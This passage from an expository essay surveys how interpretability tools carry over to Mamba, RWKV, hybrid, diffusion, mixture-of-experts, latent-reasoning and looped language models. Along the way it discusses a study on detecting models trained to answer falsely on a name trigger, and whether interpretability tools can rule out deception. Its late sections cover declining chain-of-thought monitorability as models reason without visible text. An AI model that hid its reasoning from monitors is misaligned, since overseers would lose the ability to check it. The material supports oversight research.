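m_t = a_t m_(t−1) + B_t x_tᵀ

y_t = m_tᵀ C_t

where m_t is the memory after token t and x_t is the new information from that token. The number a_t controls how much of the old memory survives. The layer stores x_t under a key B_t, and it retrieves whatever matches a query C_t. RWKV has a different update rule but the same general design. Both models still have a residual stream with one row per token, so the positions remain. But they have no attention weights, and therefore no arrows from one token to another. Token 10 can receive information from token 3 only through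 a memory that every token in between has also changed.

Some of the arrows can be recovered with algebra. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

y_t = Σ_(s≤t) (a_(s+1) ··· a_t)(C_tᵀ B_s) x_s

The number in front of x_s acts as an attention weight from token t to token s. If every a is 0.9, for example, the memory of a token seven places back has faded to 0.9⁷, or about 48% of its original strength. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a reconstruction of this kind to study Mamba. The recovered weights can be negative, need not sum to one, and leave out a short convolution that Mamba uses to blend each token with the few before it. But a researcher can compute them from numbers the model already produces, so the no-recovery premise is weak for this piece of structure.

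### Steering, lenses and probes

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three established methods on recurrent models. The first was steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make the vector, they paired answers to multiple-choice questions, with one answer in each pair showing a behaviour such as sycophancy or a survival instinct and the other not. They then averaged the activations at the answer letter for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other.

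Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. For some behaviours, it had almost no effect on either model. In a larger RWKV model, some effects were smaller than in Llama 2 but more consistent across layers.

Researchers can steer a recurrent model's state as well as its activations. Paulo and colleagues computed the difference between RWKV's states after "Use French." and "Write in English." They added half of it once, just before the model's response, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector at every token during generation. When asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French. Using both methods together worked slightly better than using one, but the effects were not additive, perhaps because steering the activations already changes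 the state.

The second method, the tuned lens, beat the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, however, it mostly returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and back. Some transformers, including GPT-2, also do this, so recurrence is not the cause.

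For the third test, the researchers trained models to answer incorrectly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They then trained linear probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob". The score is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. Logistic regression probes scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, a transformer. Probes based on the difference between average activations scored 0.78 and 0.75. When the researchers used the probes to detect unusual behaviour, BTLM had a small advantage, scoring 0.84 with logistic regression against Mamba's 0.79.

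All three methods therefore worked on recurrent models with little or no adaptation. But none of them uses attention weights. They need a vector at a known layer and token, which Mamba and RWKV also have. The results are good evidence that these methods don't depend on attention, but Paulo and colleagues did not test circuit methods, so the results don't show whether those carry over.

### Matching features between Mamba and a transformer

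Even if the same tools run on two architectures, they might find different things. The universality hypothesis is that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and algorithms. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M. The two models have the same tokenizer, training dataset and vector length.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on every layer of both models. They ran a million tokens of web text through each and recorded when every feature was active. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. To see how much of any mismatch came from the architecture, they repeated the search with two easier comparisons:

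| Pythia features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| a new set of autoencoders on the same model | 0.81 |
| a second Pythia, trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

The similarity score falls short of a perfect 1 mostly because the autoencoders find somewhat different features each time they are trained. Retraining the transformer lowers the score by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only 0.02 more. Mamba may have had a slight advantage, since its 24 layers provided twice as many candidates for a match as Pythia's 12. Single neurons were a poor basis for comparison, with almost no similarity between the two models. Matching features also appeared in a similar order across the layers. For example, a feature in Pythia's third layer was most likely to match one around Mamba's sixth.

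More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but features with correlations close to 1 typically responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues argue that two features can track the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers the correlation. This explanation is plausible, and complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models. Still, the evidence for universality is weakest for the features that researchers most want to understand. An experiment with RWKV gave similar results, with slightly lower correlations.

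### An induction circuit without attention heads

Correlated features could still have different functions. To compare their functions, Wang and colleagues looked for the induction circuit in Mamba, which has no attention heads to implement it. This circuit predicts token B when token A reappears in a text where B followed A earlier.

The researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that restricts which later components can respond to the change. They replaced B with another token and copied the resulting state, one layer at a time, into a run on the original text. At layer 17 this lowered the score for B by 8 to 10 points, whether the two As were 8 tokens apart or 128. No other layer had an effect much larger than 2 points. Further patching showed that the short convolution combines A and B, and that layer 17 stores the result in its state. When A appears again, the model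 uses the stored result to retrieve B.

This is the same algorithm as in a transformer, but Mamba writes the pair into its state one token late, at whatever follows B. Patching the input to the state at B changed the score by at most 0.01, while patching it one token later lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. Patching therefore works on Mamba too, but a researcher who patched only the position that matters in a transformer would have wrongly concluded that the layer was not involved. The delay also appeared in a task about sentences with two names, and Wang and colleagues do not know what causes it.

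### The claim that 5% of features transfer

Mohan and colleagues seem to contradict these findings. They compared Mamba-130M with GPT-2 Small and reported that only 5% of features transfer between the architectures. They also scored the models' similarity at 0.78 for activations and 0.23 for functions.

The two studies measured different things:

| | Wang and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
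| Transformer | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 Small |
| Training text | the Pile for both models | the Pile for Mamba, Wikitext-2 for GPT-2 |
| Autoencoder | expands 768 channels to 24,576 features | compresses 768 channels to 230 |
| Measure | best correlation on the same tokens | share of features called transferable |
| Result | average of 0.74 | 5% |

Mohan and colleagues' compressing autoencoder cannot give each concept its own feature if the model has more than 230 concepts, and they describe it as a summary of the main variation, not a dictionary of single meanings. The two models they compare were also trained on different text and use different tokenizers, so a mismatch could have causes other than architecture. The 5% figure appears in one sentence of an appendix, with no criterion for what counts as transferable. A strict correlation threshold would not explain such a low figure, because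 over 30% of Wang and colleagues' features had correlations above 0.95.

Both figures could be correct if features often respond to the same tokens but affect the output differently. The gap between the activation and function scores in Mohan and colleagues' paper suggests that they do, but the paper's numbers should be treated with caution. It reports that steering improved Mamba's performance by an average of 23.32% across six benchmarks, even though it gives the largest single improvement as 17.5%, on a test of following instructions. In another of its tables, the same kind of steering leaves accuracy on that test unchanged at 72.5%. So the results don't clearly conflict, and Wang and colleagues' comparison is much better controlled.

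### Hybrid models and a hidden lookup

Many newer models are hybrids, which keep a few attention layers among many recurrent ones. In Nemotron-H, four of the 52 layers are attention layers. Michalak and Abreu's *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tested whether hybrids rely only on attention to retrieve information from earlier in the text. According to Kale and colleagues, switching off the attention heads removed this ability, and the recurrent layers did not compensate.

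Kale and colleagues looked more closely with a new form of patching. Suppose a story states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office. To answer "Where is the ball?", a model must first work out "Alice", a name that the question doesn't contain. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of this prompt into a run on a second story, with facts arranged so that each explanation predicts a different answer:

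| What the copied vector carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| the finished answer from the first story | office |
| the name Alice | garden, where the second story places Alice |
| the line on which the first story gives Alice's location | kitchen, which the second story mentions on that line |

A fourth place, which none of the explanations predicts, served as a baseline. In all twelve models tested, including ordinary transformers, the copied vector's ability to make the model look up Alice peaked just before a layer with attention. Across that layer, this ability fell and the vector began to carry the finished answer instead. In Nemotron-H, attention layers accounted for 95% of this conversion on the main task, and eight heads in one layer reproduced nearly all of the effect. Recurrent layers helped carry the name to that point.

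But the recurrent layers can look up information themselves. Kale and colleagues replaced the memories of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with memories from a story that put Alice in the kitchen instead of the garden. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" relative to "garden" by 2.7 on average, and raised them in all 200 stories. The swap worked in four of the seven hybrids they tested. When the order of the facts changed, the answer mostly followed the name rather than the line number, so these layers were retrieving information by its content.

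Normally, this lookup changes the probabilities of possible answers but not the model's first choice, because attention has already selected an answer. The lookup also disappeared in Nemotron-H when the answers were numbers instead of places. Two hybrids with the same type of memory showed no sign of it, although a smaller model derived from one of them did. The architecture therefore permits the lookup but does not determine whether a model learns it.

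The model has no attention at that depth, so an attention map could not have revealed this lookup, but patching the recurrent memory did. A method that displays one component of an architecture fails on models without that component, but researchers can still use methods that intervene on the computation wherever it happens.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, often several at a time and not necessarily from left to right. Its activations are still indexed by position, but a masked position has no word to label it. Each position also has a new set of activations at every step, which adds a step axis that ordinary language models lack.

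*DLM-Scope* reports that sparse autoencoders still find understandable features in two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. Applying the method involved two decisions that do not arise for ordinary language models. The first was which token positions to train on, so the researchers trained one autoencoder on activations at masked positions and another on the rest. The second was when to steer, and they added the feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps.

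The steering score measured how much the intended concept increased, with a smaller adjustment for changes in fluency. At layer 27, the best score was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen-2.5-7B, a comparable model that generates text from left to right. At layer 14, Qwen scored slightly higher, at 0.14 to Dream's 0.11. Dream's large advantage at layer 27 may come from the repeated interventions, so it doesn't show that Dream's features are easier to understand.

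Replacing an early layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them sometimes improved Dream's predictions, whereas in ordinary models it nearly always makes them worse. The cause of the improvement is unclear, but the result complicates a standard test, because researchers usually take a small loss of performance as a sign that the reconstruction is faithful.

Circuit methods need a larger change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that many experiments measure behaviour by the predicted next token, for example by checking whether a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "yes" or "no". A model that fills several positions at once has no single next token, so researchers must first decide what to measure.

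### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation and also supplies new structure, since researchers can see which experts the router chose.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, asked whether this makes the neurons easier to interpret. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained probes that could use only a few neurons, or in the strictest version only one. Probes identified concepts much better from single neurons in experts than from single neurons in ordinary feed-forward blocks. The advantage was greater in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. Size does not seem to explain the advantage, since OLMoE, which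 uses one billion of its seven billion parameters at a time, did better than an ordinary model from the same family that uses all seven billion.

However, the comparison probably favours experts. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any layer and any expert, so a model with 64 experts per layer had 64 chances per layer, compared with one for an ordinary model. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and they acknowledge that this routing is already a rough filter.

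Herbst and colleagues also argue that whole experts have understandable roles, often narrow tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX code. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) disputes this, reporting that single experts respond to unrelated concepts but that the sequence of experts a token passes through from layer to layer has a clear meaning. In its main illustration, 500 colons took different paths according to their grammatical role. If this is right, the useful units that the architecture supplies are these paths, not the individual experts that its designers named.

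Routing also makes patching harder to interpret. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, a patch in one layer can change which experts later layers use. Researchers then can't easily separate the patch's direct effect from the effect of the change in experts. Layers can have 256 or more experts, so there are also far more possible paths to search.

### Does the second architecture come easier?

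Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the guide to activation patching, is not very worried about methods that suit only one architecture. Nobody can write a program that speaks English without using machine learning, and nobody knows how even GPT-2 does it. Heimersheim expects explaining the first language model to be much harder than explaining the second, just as a second alien mind would be easier to understand than the first. Image models seem easier to Heimersheim, so success with them counts for less.

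Some people who replied to Heimersheim still value methods that work on any architecture, for two reasons. One is that such a method is more likely to have found the algorithm the model learned, rather than a side effect of how a particular architecture implements it. The other is that language models may not be the route to general AI, in which case methods tied to them would explain the wrong systems. Another reply supports Heimersheim's conclusion on the grounds that if researchers can explain one model at a given level of capability, and make a good case for using it, they may not need to explain its rivals.

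The work on Mamba gives Heimersheim's argument some support. Researchers took years to find and describe induction circuits in transformers. Wang and colleagues already knew what to look for, and a handful of patching experiments led them to layer 17. But searching for a familiar algorithm is unlikely to reveal an unfamiliar one. The lookup in hybrid models' recurrent memory, for example, was not part of the standard account of transformers, and researchers found it only by testing layers that earlier work had given them reason to ignore.

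All the successful transfers have also been between models trained on text. Some of the similarity probably comes from language itself, since even simple word embeddings arrange the months in a circle. The evidence therefore supports the claim that explaining one architecture makes a second easier to explain when both learn from the same kind of data. It doesn't address the second group's worry about systems that might learn mainly from other kinds of data. The argument that one explained model is enough has a separate weakness, because developers would have to choose that model even if a less understood one were cheaper or more capable.

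### Splitting the weights into parts

Some methods avoid the problem by assuming less about the architecture. One extreme is to change only the inputs and observe the outputs, which works on any system but can miss whatever the chosen inputs fail to trigger. Parameter decomposition goes inside the network, but it divides up the weights instead of the activations. Heimersheim helped to develop an early version of it. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced a more practical version, stochastic parameter decomposition, in 2025. It works as follows:

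1. Write each weight matrix W as a sum of many simple pieces, u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each piece responds to one direction v in its input and produces one direction u in its output.
2. Penalise any difference between this sum and W, so that the pieces together still make up the original network.
3. For each input, have small helper networks estimate the importance g of every piece, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential).
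4. Multiply each piece by g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and penalise any change in the network's output. An essential piece stays whole, while a piece with g = 0 can shrink by any amount.
5. Penalise the total importance, so that each input relies on as few pieces as possible.

The last two steps push the helper networks' ratings in opposite directions. Step 4 damages the output if the networks rate a necessary piece as unimportant, and step 5 adds a large penalty if they rate every piece as essential.

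A small example shows how this can find the right parts. Suppose a layer copies two numbers unchanged, so W is the identity matrix. We can split W into a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second, or into pieces along the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both pairs add up to W. For the input (1, 0), the first split needs only one piece, while the second needs both, because they contribute (½, ½) and (½, −½). If the two numbers are rarely nonzero together, the penalty in step 5 favours the first split. Sparsity separated two mixed signals in the same way earlier, but here it is applied to the network's weights.

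The method needs weight matrices, a representative set of inputs and a way to measure changes in the output. It doesn't require a grid, an order of tokens or a residual stream. It assumes that a network's computation consists of parts, only a few of which matter at a time. In the first tests, the method recovered known mechanisms in small artificial networks.

Mohan and colleagues ran the method on Mamba without needing anything that resembles an attention head. They used it mainly to compute summary statistics for each layer, which pointed to a bottleneck in layer 20. They traced much of the bottleneck to one group of parameters that controls how quickly the state changes. This shows that the method can run on a recurrent language model, but not that the individual pieces have meanings a person could understand.

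### Models that describe activations in words

Another approach is to have a language model translate activations into text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* covers two versions. In Patchscopes, a researcher copies an activation from the model under study into the same model's processing of a separate prompt, written so that the model's continuation will describe what the activation contains. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations, using examples from prompts with known properties. For instance, if a prompt tells the model under study to speak like a pirate, the model being trained receives the activations that follow and learns to answer a question about the speaker's style.

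A describer does not need a layout that a person can see. Shuffling the 196 patches of an image model would ruin its heat maps, but a describer trained on the shuffled rows could learn to use them. It could also learn to use mixed channels, since it can learn any fixed rotation. Reading a recurrent model's memory would take more work, because the memory is a matrix and the describer would need a way to take a matrix as input.

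The main difficulty is checking the answers. A fluent description may come from the describer's knowledge of what usually appears in such contexts, so its plausibility is weak evidence, as it was for the features of the GPT-2 with random weights. A describer also learns from cases where researchers know the right answer, but they would most like to use it where they do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that failing to find deception in a sparse autoencoder or similar stand-in for a model does not prove its absence in the original. The same is true when a describer mentions no deception.

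Researchers can test a description of an activation by editing the activation. If a describer labels an activation as representing Paris, researchers can replace it with one that the describer labels as Rome and check whether the model's later answers change accordingly. This test works on any architecture whose activations they can edit.

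## Models that reason outside the token sequence

Many language models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer it. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) uses the example of Carmen, who takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. To calculate how long she takes to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, a model might write 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. Each step has a place in the token sequence, so a researcher can find the step that produced 30 by reading the text, then patch the activations there.

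In latent reasoning, the model carries out reasoning steps in internal vectors instead of writing them out as tokens. The position axis still exists, but it no longer shows where one step ends and the next begins. Some developers build models specifically for this, and there are two main designs.

### Feeding a vector back as the next input

An ordinary model uses the last layer's vector to pick a token, then looks up that token's input vector, which becomes the input at the next position. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the token from this cycle. Their method, Coconut, has four steps:

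1. The model processes the question, followed by a marker that opens latent mode.
2. It takes the last layer's vector at the marker and uses it directly as the input at the next position.
3. It does the same with the vector at that position, and so on for a fixed number of positions, usually six.
4. A second marker closes latent mode, and the model writes its answer as text.

Training gradually replaces written steps with latent ones. The model first learns from complete written solutions. Each later stage removes one more step from the start of the solution and puts one or two latent steps in its place. Training scores the model only on the remaining text, so it doesn't directly push the latent steps to copy the words they replace.

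Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with GPT-2 on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 34.1% of them, compared with 42.9% for a model that wrote out its reasoning and 16.5% for one that answered immediately. Without the gradual schedule, Coconut solved 14.4%. On ProsQA, a logic task about chains of categories ("every lempus is a rorpus"), Coconut scored 97.0%, and the model that wrote out its reasoning scored 77.5%.

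In this design, the place to look for a step is a numbered latent position rather than a token. Like a token, the position has a vector at every layer, so "layer 5, latent step 3" identifies one vector in every run. But the position has no word attached to it.

### Running the same layers many times

The second design adds computation between tokens. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers, four of which run repeatedly:

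e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

Here P is a prelude of two layers that turns the tokens x into vectors e, R is a block of four layers that repeats, and C is a coda of two layers that produces the next-token probabilities p. The state s has one row per token. R receives e in every loop, so the original input stays available. The number of loops, r, varied randomly during training, so a user can choose it later. With 32 loops, the computation is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep, although the model has only eight distinct layers.

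Other looped models repeat the whole stack of layers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the effective depth of a model of either type as

L_eff = L_fixed + T L_loop

where T is the number of loops, L_loop is the number of layers that repeat and L_fixed is the number that run once. Developers have taken the design beyond prototypes. According to *Looped World Models* (2026), the looped model Ouro went through the full modern training process, including instruction tuning, and performed like ordinary models with two to three times as many parameters.

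Looping doesn't change the token positions, but a layer number no longer identifies a single step in the computation. The third layer of the block runs 32 times, so a researcher also has to specify which loop. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls each run of a layer a virtual layer.

Activation patching can target one virtual layer. A ten-token prompt then has 1,320 sites instead of 80, so the search takes longer, but the method is the same. Because the starting state is random, two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to their prompts unless the researcher uses the same starting numbers in both. Methods that edit weights are less precise. Deleting an attention head from the block deletes it from all 32 loops, so the researcher can't tell from the result in which loop the head mattered.

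### Losing the text and losing the index

These designs take away readable text, but they do not take away the numbering of steps:

| Model | Where to look for a step | Readable text | Numbered places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | token positions | yes | yes, but the number varies between runs |
| Coconut | latent positions | no | yes, usually a fixed number |
| Looped model | loop and layer, at each token | none between tokens | yes |
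| Ordinary model answering immediately | layer, at each token | no | yes |

Coconut's numbered steps are more convenient for patching than written text. Two written solutions to similar problems may reach 30 one at the 12th token and the other at the 25th, so a researcher has to match tokens by role, as Haklay and colleagues do with their schemas. Two Coconut runs both have six latent steps, so the researcher can match them by number.

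Some designs are less regular. Hao and colleagues also used a small classifier to determine when the model leaves latent mode, and this worked about as well as a fixed length. In Mixture-of-Recursions, the number of loops varies by token. With either design, step 5 in one run may have no counterpart in another, although a researcher can still count the steps in each.

A latent step's fixed number also doesn't guarantee that it plays the same role in every problem, and only experiments can show whether it does. Step 3 could hold the first multiplication in one problem and nothing useful in the next, much like the DINOv2 vectors that stopped describing their patches.

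### Decoding arithmetic from latent steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters to reason latently, using Coconut and a related method, CODI. CODI trains a latent reasoner to match an internal vector of a model that writes out its steps.

The researchers first checked whether the latent steps affected the models' answers by ending latent mode early. On two logic datasets, including ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with six. Models with written reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps to settle on an answer. The latent reasoning models needed some of their steps only on the arithmetic problems, so the researchers tried to decode latent steps only for those problems.

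They applied the logit lens to each latent step and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. For the problem about Carmen, the GPT-2 Coconut model's first vector had 3 and 10 among its top three tokens, and the second had 30 in first place. Two steps later, the top three included 5 and 8. The next vector had 40 in first place, and the last had 70. These numbers match the expected solution in order, but the multiplication and addition signs are missing because the models rarely encoded them.

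To check this at scale, they wrote a program that starts from the final answer and searches backwards for the numbers that lead to it. Among problems the GPT-2 Coconut model solved correctly, the program found the dataset's own solution 54% of the time. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the program take numbers from the question raised it to 93%. The other three models reached 65–71% under the most generous rule but only 8–17% without numbers from the question, because they mostly encoded intermediate results rather than the numbers that went into them. As a control, the program searched for solutions to five unrelated problems of the same length and found one at most 8% of the time.

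This search requires a known solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe devised a second method that proposes a calculation for each latent step and tests it by editing the question. If a step seems to hold 10 × 3 = 30, changing the 3 to a 6 should change the decoded number to 60. They made three such edits for each step. For the GPT-2 Coconut model, they found a full solution in 93% of correctly answered problems when at least one of the three edits had to work, and in 67% when all three did. With the larger Llama model, Coconut's rate was up to 49 percentage points lower. The method also worked much less often on wrong answers, which researchers would most want to explain.

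The edits show that the decoded numbers follow the question, but not that the model uses those numbers to reach its answer, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim otherwise. They also point out that both training methods used written solutions, which may be why the latent steps resemble written ones. The logit lens may work less well on models that learn latent reasoning during general training, such as Geiping and colleagues' model, which needs no worked examples.

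### The same patterns in models without feedback

Hao and colleagues drew a more ambitious conclusion, that Coconut performs a breadth-first search in its latent steps, keeping several routes open and dropping the bad ones as it goes. They made the model switch back to text after one or two latent steps and measured the probability of each category it might name next. In one problem, "lempus" was the most likely category after one step, with a probability of 0.33. After two steps, the most likely was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 0.87.

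Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested this with a control. They trained GPT-2 on Coconut's schedule but filled the latent positions with fixed learned tokens, so no vector went back into the model. The control showed the same apparent search. When they kept the feedback but changed the training schedule, the pattern reversed. The control's tokens also matched the steps of arithmetic solutions more often than CODI's did. So neither pattern is evidence that feeding vectors back produces the reasoning.

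They then removed the latent steps from the trained models and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Logic task | Without latent steps | Arithmetic | Without latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

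The logic task was ProsQA, and Coconut's high score on it had been the main evidence for latent search. Removing the steps barely changed Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA, which agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results, but its accuracy on arithmetic collapsed.

The model with the altered schedule did better at arithmetic without its latent steps, possibly because its training kept returning to earlier stages with more written reasoning, so it could go back to writing when the latent steps were gone. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found something similar in models they trained to answer immediately, with latent reasoning, or with written reasoning. On arithmetic, latent reasoning ranged from 2.4 points worse than answering immediately to 5.9 points better, and it was 3.5 to 29.3 points worse than written reasoning. A model may therefore need latent steps because it has learned no other way to solve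 a problem, even if they are not a particularly good way to solve it.

Removal can't show whether a model uses the steps when they are present, so Aswal and colleagues also patched them between runs on different problems and computed

IE = 1 − KL_patched / KL_corrupted

where each KL measures how far that run's output probabilities are from those of the original run. If the difference is 2 before patching and 0.5 after, IE is 0.75, meaning that the patch restored three quarters of the original behaviour. On the logic task, patching latent steps restored nothing, while patching the question's tokens restored a lot. On arithmetic, patching single latent steps had a small effect. Patching all of them together had the largest effect of any site in both Coconut models and in CODI, even though the question's tokens still came from the wrong problem.

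Researchers can therefore use the step numbering, but if they patch one step at a time they will miss most of what the steps do jointly. Latent steps can also influence a model without helping it, since the model with the altered schedule responded strongly to its latent steps but did better without them.

Other studies have used similar tools on harder tasks or larger models. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) corrupts one input at a time and restores one activation at each layer and latent step. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, it finds intermediate states in tasks with fewer than three hops, so longer chains seem harder to trace. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) trains probes on latent steps in models with up to 8 billion parameters, then adjusts the steps along the directions the probes found. It reports that this improves reasoning without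 retraining. This is better evidence than decoding alone because it shows that the directions affect behaviour, though it doesn't show that the model normally relies on them.

### What happens inside the loops

The evidence so far is mostly against treating each loop of a looped model as one step of reasoning. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* found that many looped models settle into a constant cycle. If the block has four layers, their states might be a, b, c, d in one loop and a, b, c, d again in the next. Each layer's attention pattern then stays fixed as well, so if a model has settled by loop 20, loop 30 repeats the same computation.

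The same paper found that each loop repeats the stages that an ordinary model goes through once, from its first layer to its last. A loop is therefore more like a complete pass through a small model than like one line of a written solution. Geiping and colleagues also found that school mathematics benefits from more loops than simple science questions do. In prompts that involve numbers, the states of some tokens moved in orbits instead of settling at a point. Given Aswal and colleagues' results, it would take an intervention to show that the model calculates with these orbits.

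Order still matters within the loops. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compared models of equal depth, including one that runs four layers six times. Swapping a single layer reduced this model's performance considerably more than the others', both at predicting the last word of a passage and at keeping track of variables. Attention's contribution to the residual stream also rose and fell in a cycle of four layers. If someone unrolled the model into 24 layers and hid the loop numbers, a researcher could still recover them from this cycle, or more simply by noticing that the weights repeat every four layers.

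Decoding has to be adapted because the loop's output passes through the coda before it becomes a prediction. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) therefore uses a coda lens alongside the logit lens on Geiping and colleagues' model. The coda lens passes an intermediate state through the coda's layers first, so that the output matrix receives the kind of vector it was trained on. The decoded result therefore reflects the coda's computation as well as the intermediate state.

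### Ordinary models that don't write out their reasoning

A transformer can reason without text even if it has no feedback or loops. For example, a model that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin before producing a word has taken two steps in its layers. How much a model can do this way has changed recently.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts ordinary text better. Lowering perplexity is the central aim of pretraining, so the ability to reason without written steps grows as pretraining improves. Some architectural changes increased it further.

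The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has observed the same trend in tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives AISI's figures for mathematics in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and gives a similar but very uncertain estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

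Astra is an imperfect example of an ordinary model, however. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported in September 2026 that a new technique improved the model's performance while making less of its thinking visible, and other coverage identified the technique as looping. The estimate based on broader tasks showed clear gains on problems that require many steps in sequence, where extra depth should help most. The jump from six minutes to 40 may therefore be partly due to architecture. The relation with perplexity is better evidence that no architectural change is necessary.

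The size of the architectural change is also in dispute. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation, with an introduction, of an article by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, OpenAI's chief scientist put the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Geiping and colleagues' model, by comparison, reaches a depth more than 16 times its eight layers. Raschka argues that looping has not been shown to shorten written reasoning, and that stronger models probably write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He may well be right about the length of the text, but this doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding, which concerns what a model can solve with no text at all.

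The ordinary models matter more than the looped ones for the argument about architecture. They have the same token positions and numbered layers as their predecessors, so the tools that rely on those still run, but a smaller share of their reasoning appears in words. A transformer's architecture never guaranteed that share, because it requires the model to produce tokens one after another but doesn't require those tokens to contain the steps of the solution.

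## Whether more capable models will have less built-in structure

According to the loss premise, more general future models will have less built-in structure. The argument tends to conflate three senses of "general": accepting more kinds of input, having fewer built-in assumptions about the data, and performing well on more tasks. People mostly want to inspect models that perform well on many tasks, so the argument works only if better performance tends to come with fewer built-in assumptions.

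A model can have less built-in structure and also be less capable. A network made only of fully connected layers accepts any fixed-length list of numbers, and nothing in its design specifies which of them are related. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, trained such networks on ImageNet photographs, and the best classified 31.7% correctly. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, classified 69.7% correctly, although it also received larger images. Most language models have built-in structure too, including a tokenizer, a fixed reading order and a mask, and they perform far more tasks than either of these networks.

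### Sutton's argument

The best-known case for the loss premise is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues from the history of AI that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and the built-in knowledge later holds the system back. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and build in only methods that can discover such things.

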